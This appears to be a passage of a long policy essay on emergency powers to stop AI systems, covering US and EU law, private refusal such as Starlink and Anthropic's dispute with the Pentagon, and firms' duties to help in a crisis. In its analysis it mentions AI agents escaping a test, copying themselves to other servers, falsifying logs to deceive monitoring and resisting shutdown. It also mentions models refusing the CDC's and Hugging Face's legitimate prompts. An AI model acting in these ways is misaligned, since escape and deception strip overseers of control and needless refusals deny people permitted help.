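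If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the government's realistic option is to go to court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough, and such an order can last up to 14 days. But the government still needs a legal claim, evidence to support it and a defendant, and there is no obvious defendant when an agent has copied itself to an unknown data centre.

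The white paper also points out that current proposals mostly cover who should decide to stop a system and include little about how to carry out that decision.

### *Youngstown* and the limits of emergency power

None of these statutes plainly lets a president order an American company to switch off its own model. A president might give the order anyway and claim that the emergency itself supplied the power. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952).

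In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the nation's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief. He reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action, and the steel companies sued.

The Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Congress had passed laws allowing some seizures, including the requisition power then in the Defense Production Act. The government conceded that it had not met the laws' conditions, and called one of the procedures too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered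 a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An emergency matters most when Congress has been silent, because the outcome then, Jackson thought, may depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory.

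On this test, an order under IEEPA to close a foreign group's cloud account would have strong legal support. The legality of ordering an American developer to suspend a hosted model for two days during an attack would be much less certain. The government would have a better case if the order was short and narrow and the president reported it to Congress at once. Seizing a data centre and putting federal staff in charge would be the hardest to defend. Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it lapse, which opponents would cite as evidence that Congress did not want the government to have that power. The government could reply that Congress did not prohibit seizures by letting the power lapse.

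*Youngstown* leaves room for some emergency action without a statute. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman because Congress had laid down procedures and Truman had not followed them. Clark added that a president has extensive power in a grave national emergency if Congress has provided no procedure. Congress has provided none for runaway AI agents, so a president facing them could argue that this power applies. A badly designed AI emergency law could therefore leave a president with less room to act than no law at all, because the president would have to follow its procedure even if it proved too slow.

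The case also shows that courts may act too slowly to help in an emergency. A district judge blocked the seizure after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended his order, and the government held the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, nearly eight weeks after it took them. That was fast for a constitutional case, but the main attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. In an emergency that short, a company would have to decide for itself whether to obey an order that might be unlawful, and the courts would rule afterwards.

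### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations for filling the gap in federal law at state level, including an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). He accused the federal government of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

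UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan that would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

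The plan also covers some of the practical work that Colgan and colleagues find missing elsewhere. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test them regularly, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The tests would check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would remain responsible for containing a failure, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. According to the plan, models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to stop.

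None of this is law. UA.News reports that California currently lacks the authority to shut down models immediately in this way, and the legislature would have to grant it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he intends to work with legislators on it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, lists three unenacted shutdown proposals in California and Congress as of 23 November. It criticizes them for leaving the triggers undefined.

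### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union has a law that lets officials take an AI model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. The Commission can then request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

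A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions and may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The procedure is better suited to building a regulatory case than to stopping an attack. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these measures. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which has a right to be heard and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. Officials can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, but they still need enough evidence to survive a court challenge. A fine comes even later, so it works only as a deterrent.

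National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, meaning products built on models. If a system presents a risk, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period they set, of up to 15 working days.

The July 2026 attack exposes a possible gap in the AI Act, which generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model was behind most of the attack, so OpenAI could have argued that the Commission had no power over it. The Commission would have had a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but played only a small part. The power to withdraw a model from the market is also of limited use when the danger comes from inside the developer's laboratory. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

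### Duties to report

Officials can use these powers only if they know about the emergency, so lawmakers have also required developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines below come mainly from Zhang and colleagues, and the 15-day California limit comes from Al Bayan.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other limits for other harms |
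| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary code for meeting a binding duty |

In the EU, the AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, and a company that hasn't signed it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems.

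California may shorten its limits. Newsom's recommendations would replace the 15 days with 48 hours, and keep 24 hours for imminent catastrophes.

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, so a 72-hour limit from discovery would not have made it disclose sooner. The California law might not have required a report, since nobody was injured. The agents' falsified logs could count as deception that subverts a developer's monitoring, but OpenAI could reply that the deception happened during a test or did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

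Officials who receive a report also need the power to act on it. Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services within 24 hours that an agent has escaped and is attacking water companies. The office can warn the companies, alert the police and call in federal agencies, but it has no clear power to make the developer suspend the model or to make the cloud provider close an account. If the developer had illegally failed to report the incident, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but that would come months after the attack. The EU's AI Office both receives the reports and has powers over the model, so officials would know whom to ask, but the procedure would still be slow.

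Victims and bystanders are another source of information, as Hugging Face was in July. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some legal claims when they share information about threats with the government or each other, but it doesn't require them to share. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws, depends on the law's protections. The Senate's text gives the law and the Defense Production Act the same new expiry date, 12 December, when the US government could have less information and less power to respond.

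### How narrow should the trigger be?

New emergency laws would fill some of these gaps, but they could also give officials powers they are reluctant to give up. In October 2026, Kevin Frazier argued at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, for strict limits on such powers. He does not deny that an AI emergency could happen, but he worries that public fear will lead officials to claim emergency powers before one occurs. He cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity.

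Frazier points out that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property, and he fears that governors could use all of these against AI with lasting results. His evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had already used the powers, by which time the question had become partisan. He would rather settle the rules in advance:

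- A governor should need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own unchecked warning should not be enough.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Declarations should have a fixed length, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators should list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

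The time limits seem right and have few drawbacks. A governor could act alone for two weeks, and a legislature that agreed about the danger could extend that in an afternoon. The requirement for independent findings is harder to accept. A body independent of the company involved can't report until somebody knows which company that is, so the requirement could delay a governor in the first hours of a real crisis, although Frazier says his reforms would not. In July 2026, nobody knew which company was involved until a week after the attack had ended. In the invented attack on the water companies, the software would keep spreading while the governor waited for proof.

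Wasil and colleagues offer the strongest arguments for the other side. They argue that governments should prepare for plausible threats, because scientists may not agree about a danger until an emergency is very close. In their loss-of-control scenario, the model behaves like a helpful assistant, and its evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. It might then be impossible to establish objectively that the model was dangerous until it had escaped. They agree with Frazier that triggers should be set in advance, but disagree about how much certainty a trigger should require.

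Broad triggers for emergency orders create a risk of false alarms as well as abuse. If an official responds to a false alarm by switching off a model that hospitals, banks and freight companies depend on, the order could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The evidence required should therefore rise with the damage an order could do. Visible harm and a shortage of time could be enough for brief, reversible orders, such as preserving logs, isolating a network or suspending a suspicious account for 72 hours, even before the cause is known. Suspending a widely used model, or keeping any order in force beyond the first days, should require evidence about the cause.

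Frazier's 14-day vote would fit this arrangement fairly well. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after they began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems, so legislators voting on day 14 would have known whose system was responsible. But they would have learned this mostly from OpenAI, because the outside investigators had not yet arrived.

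## When private leaders act for the government or refuse it

Private leaders can change the course of an emergency without any authority over other people, either by doing what the government cannot (private substitution) or by withholding what it needs (private refusal). The brewery's owner in the town without water would be substituting for the county if he sent out his tankers before anyone ordered him to. He would be refusing if he kept the tankers in the yard, or if he sent them out on condition that they skip one neighbourhood.

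Refusal covers declining to sell, selling with conditions, and switching off a service that the government already uses. Refusal does the most harm when officials have come to rely on the service and let the alternatives go. The three cases below are a bank panic, a war and a contract dispute over an AI model. None was an AI crisis, but in each, officials wanted something that a private leader controlled.

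### The Panic of 1907

In 1907 the United States had no central bank, so no public institution could lend freely to a sound bank that faced a run. New York's trust companies were especially exposed because they took deposits much as banks did but kept less cash in reserve, and most did not belong to the clearing house through which the banks settled payments and helped each other.

In mid-October a group of speculators tried to corner the shares of a copper company and failed. Depositors began to withdraw their money from banks tied to the group, and on 22 October the run reached the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest trust companies in the city. It paid out about $8 million in a few hours and then closed.

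J. P. Morgan was a 70-year-old banker with no public office. He had sent Benjamin Strong, a younger banker, to examine the Knickerbocker's books, but Strong couldn't tell in the time available whether the company was solvent, and Morgan let it fail. The next day the run spread to the Trust Company of America. Strong judged that company sound, and Morgan organised loans to keep it open. George Cortelyou, the Treasury secretary, came to New York and deposited about $25 million of federal money in the city's national banks. The Treasury could not lend directly to the trust companies, so its help reached them only through bankers working with Morgan.

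In the following days, Morgan's group raised more than $23 million in one afternoon to keep the stock exchange open and agreed to buy $30 million of New York City's bonds so that the city could pay its bills.

The rescue that drew the most criticism came in early November. The brokerage Moore & Schley had borrowed heavily against shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, and its failure could have set off more runs. Morgan wanted U.S. Steel, which he had helped create, to buy the Tennessee company. He also wanted the trust companies to put up $25 million to support the weaker trusts, and he kept their presidents locked in his library until they agreed, shortly before five in the morning. On 4 November, before the market opened, two men from U.S. Steel called on President Theodore Roosevelt, who told them he would not object to the purchase. The country's largest steelmaker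 took over a competitor based on information that its own side had supplied and nobody had time to check.

The best case for Morgan is that the government had little money left. *Lessons from the Panic of 1907* (Tallman and Moen, 1990) reports that the Treasury put $37.6 million into New York's national banks in the last days of October and had only about $5 million of working cash by mid-November. Cortelyou could not have paid for a much larger rescue. But Morgan also decided which firms would survive, based on one night's reading. The Knickerbocker reopened the following March, so it may have been worth saving. One of the rescues also enlarged a company in which Morgan had an interest.

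Congress reacted slowly. In 1908 it passed a law that let banks issue emergency currency and set up a commission to study reform. In 1911 the federal government sued to break up U.S. Steel, partly over the Tennessee purchase, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1920. A House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo investigated the "money trust", a small group of financiers said to control the country's credit, and questioned Morgan in December 1912. It reported that the directors of his firm and a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies.

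President Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913. It created regional reserve banks that could lend to their members in a panic, under a board in Washington that the president appointed. Work on reform had begun years before the Pujo inquiry, but the inquiry strengthened the argument for public control and against a rival plan that would have left bankers in charge. Morgan had died that March, so if another panic had come that summer, the country would have had to rely on the emergency currency and on whoever could take his place.

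### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers knocked out thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for help. Musk replied within hours that Starlink was active in Ukraine, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February.

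The American and Polish governments, among others, bought many of Ukraine's Starlink terminals. CNN reported in October 2022 that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in September to take over the costs, which the company put at nearly $400 million for the following year. Musk later said that SpaceX would keep paying. By then Ukraine's army was using Starlink to direct artillery and fly drones, and had no comparable alternative.

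People often confuse two separate accounts of what Musk did that autumn. One concerns Crimea, where Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet lost their connection. Isaacson (2023), in the biography *Elon Musk*, wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk answered that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions barred him from activating the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. The drones' crews had believed that coverage extended to Crimea, so for them the effect was much the same as if he had switched it off.

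The other account is more serious and less certain. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. It said soldiers lost contact with each other and drones watching Russian forces lost their connections. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the dispute remains publicly unresolved.

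In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, confirmed that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

Contracts later moved some of these decisions to governments. Isaacson writes that public agencies paid for more service in Ukraine and the military worked out the terms of use. SpaceX also launched Starshield, a military version of Starlink, and lets government customers decide how to use it. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine but withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check whether SpaceX may still restrict coverage during an operation.

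The change partly replaced Ukraine's dependence on Musk with dependence on Washington. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk said this was false.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions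 for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order is also the source for most of the events described below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement |
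| 27 February | President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal designations |
| 4 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington |
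| 26 March | The San Francisco court suspended the measures before it |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force while it heard the case |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court ruled for the government, two to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |

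Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress wrote both to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received such a designation before. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the differences in the laws' wording, which largely explain how the government could lose on one law and win on the other.

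| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Possible reach | Contracts for military information systems | Defence contracts, with possible extension to civilian agencies after a review |
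| Ruling | Designation struck down in San Francisco | Designation upheld in Washington |

The government argues that Anthropic might be unreliable in war. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government has since backed away from its claim of backdoor access, because Anthropic showed, unchallenged, that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government still fears that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer said there was a real prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She also argued that the department had needed to act quickly.

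Anthropic replied that a department that distrusts a product can simply stop buying it. Amodei gave practical as well as moral reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

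In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited the timing of the sanctions, a day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth's description of the company's "arrogance". She also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and concluded instead that the department had acted over the contract and not the speech. The judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but said the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In their view, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is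 manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

Some facts fit Lin's account better. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a potential saboteur. So is the government's later cooperation with the company on Mythos, a model that can find security flaws. But the department had a legitimate concern about suppliers who restrict military tools, even if it chose a poor way to address it. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, took roughly that position.

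On 18 November, the government asked the full court not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

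The commercial damage looks smaller than Anthropic feared. The company told the court in San Francisco that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Yet Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Lin's early suspension of the broadest measures may have helped limit the damage. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win.

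### When help becomes dependence

Morgan and Musk could help quickly because they had the means at hand and needed almost nobody's approval. Their defenders can fairly argue that without them, help would probably have come too late in October 1907 or February 2022. A government that refused such offers on principle would be sacrificing depositors or soldiers.

A government depends on a private helper when it cannot replace the helper before serious harm follows and the helper can change the terms alone. Ukraine was in that position by the autumn of 2022. The Pentagon was less exposed in 2026, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but the change still took months. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, notes that the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The department gave its units 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products.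 On 10 September, Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the classified AI workload had moved. Six months is quick for a change of supplier but too slow to help in a three-day attack.

Private rescues may remove the pressure to build a public alternative. The experience of 1907 points partly the other way, since seeing one banker decide who would survive helped persuade Congress to act. But that took six years, and the country was lucky with the timing. In Ukraine, governments acted within months, though they bought better terms from SpaceX rather than building their own satellites. Governments can sign a contract much faster than they can build a public institution. The contract can settle in advance who may restrict the service and how much notice they must give, but it can't provide a replacement if the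 company breaks it.

In AI, the companies that governments might rely on also rely on each other. Anthropic rents a large share of its computing power from SpaceX. Musk said in November that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. A government that depended on Claude in an emergency would therefore also depend indirectly on Musk's opinion of Anthropic. Officials should ask how quickly they could replace a developer's suppliers, as well as the developer itself.

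### A safeguard or a private veto

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, and makes the best case that refusal amounts to a private veto. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping control over which lawful operations those systems may serve. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a company's chief executive. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If the model's maker, the cloud provider and the satellite operator each set their own limits, a commander's lawful plan may breach one of them.

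The argument for refusal as a safeguard starts from the developer's knowledge of how its product fails. A use can be lawful and still be reckless, especially where legislators have not caught up with the technology. Amodei was better placed than Hegseth to judge whether Claude could reliably identify a target, though not whether the country needed autonomous weapons. If a supplier must agree to everything the law allows, the officials who want to use the system are also the only people who can block that use. A company that expects to be punished for refusing may also hesitate to report that its product is dangerous.

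Which reading fits depends mostly on whether the government has alternatives, and on when and how the company sets its limits. If a company announces a rule before anyone relies on the product, officials can plan around it or choose another supplier, but they can do neither if the company decides in the middle of an operation. A general rule also gives a company less power than a right to approve each use, because the company cannot use the rule to favour one operation over another.

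On these tests Anthropic's refusal looks more like a safeguard. Its two limits were in the existing terms, it defended them openly, and other suppliers were available. Michael's disputed account is evidence against this view. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have given the company a say over individual operations, which is what Hegseth claimed to fear.

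Musk's refusal over Crimea was closer to a veto, because Ukraine had no other network and its crews did not know where the coverage ended. In his defence, he declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one, and he says he would have followed a presidential order. If Reuters is right about Kherson, his action there was a clear private veto, because he cut off a service that soldiers were using in battle.

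The September ruling goes too far in the other direction. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could treat a software company as a supply chain risk merely because it can push out an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. In an AI crisis, responders would want a developer to be able to suspend access and push updates. Under this ruling, a hosted model that nobody could suspend or patch would be a safer purchase, even though it would be more dangerous in an emergency. Contracts could reduce the conflict by letting the developer suspend a model for a specific safety fault, with immediate notice to the customer and a fallback already in place.

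A model can also refuse a task without any leader deciding that it should. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Hugging Face also had prompts refused while it was investigating the July attack. An agency can discover such refusals before an outbreak by testing the model on its emergency tasks, and can then arrange different access or choose another model.

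## Obligation: what firms owe in a crisis

Morgan broke no law when he let the Knickerbocker fail, and Musk would have broken none by ignoring Ukraine's request for help. Either refusal would be wrong only if the man owed the help. Few laws yet require firms to report AI incidents, and fewer require them to do anything more, so what firms owe in an AI crisis depends largely on their promises and on moral arguments.

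### Five grounds for an obligation

Suppose the malicious software in the water companies turns out to be an agent that escaped from a developer's test. Several firms might owe help to the people without safe water, each for a different reason:

- The developer caused the harm, because its test let the agent out.
- A cloud provider profited from it, because it charged for the computers on which the agent ran.
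- A security firm is best able to act, because it already has a tool that removes the software.
- A rival developer promised, a year earlier, to lend engineers to anyone attacked by a runaway agent.
- The water companies have a role that carries the duty, because their customers can't buy tap water from anyone else.

The political philosopher David Miller examined how such grounds compete in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). He calls the special duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility" and considers four possible grounds for it: causing the harm, being to blame for it, being able to relieve it, and sharing a community with the victims. His later book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) adds benefiting from the harm. No single ground works in every case. The firm that caused the damage may be bankrupt, and a rule that always chose the firm most able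 to help would burden companies that had prepared for an emergency and excuse those that hadn't.

Miller's solution is a "connection theory", in which each ground for responsibility is a link between the victims and someone who could help them. If only one firm has a link, the duty falls on that firm. If several do, the strength of each link determines who owes what, but Miller offers no formula for comparing the links.

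This flexibility means the theory can let states escape the duty to remedy suffering that they caused and are to blame for, as Brooks argues in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. Similarly, a careless developer could leave the repairs to a more capable competitor. Miller can reply that leaving the victims with nobody to help them would be worse. In a passage Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it.

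The two positions are easier to reconcile if the duty to act is separate from the duty to pay. The security firm would clean the water companies' systems tonight and the developer would get the bill, but this requires some way to make the developer pay. Brooks also complains that no international mechanism holds the responsible states to account. Firms in the same country can at least take each other to court, though a claim against a foreign developer could take years.

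Promises and roles can determine which firms have to help before an emergency begins. A developer that has promised to lend engineers can't refuse on the grounds that another firm is more capable.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. They ran three survey rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

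The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high for most risks. The people affected by AI mostly scored 2 to 3, although the experts rated them and AI users as the most vulnerable. One participant thought governments had even more responsibility than companies, because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

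The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and the scores don't separate the three. A developer could score 5 because it creates the risk, because it has the skills to reduce it, or both. The experts were also judging who should address risks in general, and responsibility can be different in an emergency. They gave providers of computing and data infrastructure comparatively low scores, yet in the first hours of an attack the cloud provider may be the only firm that can close the account being used. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

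### Dunfee's argument for a duty to rescue

A firm that caused an emergency clearly owes something, but it is harder to show that a firm does when its only connection is that it can help. Thomas Dunfee, a business ethicist, examined the harder case in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes* (2006), using the example of drug companies and AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. The companies had not caused the epidemic, but they had the drugs and the expertise. Some had already cut their prices, in GSK's case under public pressure. Dunfee argued that the companies owed more than occasional generosity.

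His argument can be reconstructed in five premises:

1. A catastrophe is under way, and the victims cannot save themselves.
2. A particular firm has a competence that the rescue needs and that others lack.
3. Anyone who alone can rescue people from grave harm, at a bearable cost, must make a serious attempt.
4. This applies to companies as well as to individuals, so managers may spend the company's money on a rescue.
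5. What firms already spend on social causes can be used to set the least that a firm must contribute.

It follows that the firm must devote substantial resources to its best efforts at rescue.

The first premise was easy to establish for AIDS, which had been killing people for two decades. In an AI crisis, a firm may have to decide within hours whether there is a catastrophe, and it could send its best engineers to a false alarm while a real attack began elsewhere. The duty can therefore start with small steps, such as answering a call from the water companies and looking at a sample of the software. These waste little effort if the alarm proves false.

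Few firms are unique, which is a problem for the second premise. When the leading hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests in July 2026, the company found an open-weight model that would do the work. If three security firms could each remove the software from the water companies, no security firm is unique, and each may wait for the other two. But whether a firm is unique depends on the time available, as the Pentagon's slow change of supplier showed. Where several firms could act in time, it seems more sensible to say that they share the duty than that nobody has it, although they then need to agree on who goes first.

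A duty to help doesn't give a firm a right to command, though its managers may read the third premise that way. If the firm must lead the rescue because only it can, they may conclude that they should also decide whom to rescue and on what terms, as Morgan did in 1907. But a doctor who treats a passenger on a flight doesn't take over the aircraft, and a firm can likewise offer its tool to the water companies and let public officials set the order in which they receive it. This argument is weaker when no official is available to set the order. The firm must then choose, and the most one can ask is that it publish its reasons and give up the choice as soon as somebody with authority can take over.

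The economist Milton Friedman objected to the fourth premise. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for the company's owners, so a manager who spends profits on a public cause is spending other people's money. In his view, the manager is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments.

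Friedman's essay leaves more room for duties than its title suggests. He expected managers to obey the law and ordinary ethical custom, and to compete without deception or fraud. By those standards, a developer can't keep a harmful agent running to protect this quarter's revenue, or mislead the people the agent has harmed. His objection is strongest when a firm spends heavily to help strangers it hasn't harmed. Even then, one can reply that the owners would have a duty to help if they were at the scene with the only means of rescue, and that they can't escape this duty by hiring a manager. Some owners have also accepted the cost in advance by investing in public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the owners' returns.

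Dunfee's last premise limits what a firm must give, because a firm that had to keep giving until nobody needed help would soon have nothing left. He sets the minimum at the largest of four amounts: the firm's spending on social initiatives in the past year, its five-year trend, its industry's average and the national average. If the first two were $40 million and $45 million, and the averages implied $60 million and $50 million for a firm of its size, the firm would owe at least $60 million. A firm may owe less if it is in financial difficulty, and it may continue other social projects that have an equally compelling rationale.

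This gives managers a number to budget for, but the number fits AI emergencies poorly. It measures annual spending, whereas the water companies need particular engineers on a particular night. It is also a minimum, so it sets no point at which the firm may stop. A time limit would work better. For example, a firm could owe a response team's help for two weeks, after which the government would have to pay for the team or find a replacement.

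### Four duties

Together, the five grounds and Dunfee's argument support four duties. The more burdensome a duty is, the stronger the connection needed to impose it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main grounds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To warn | Any firm with credible evidence that others are in danger | Cause, role, or simply knowing what the victim doesn't | Keep details that would help an attacker out of public notices |
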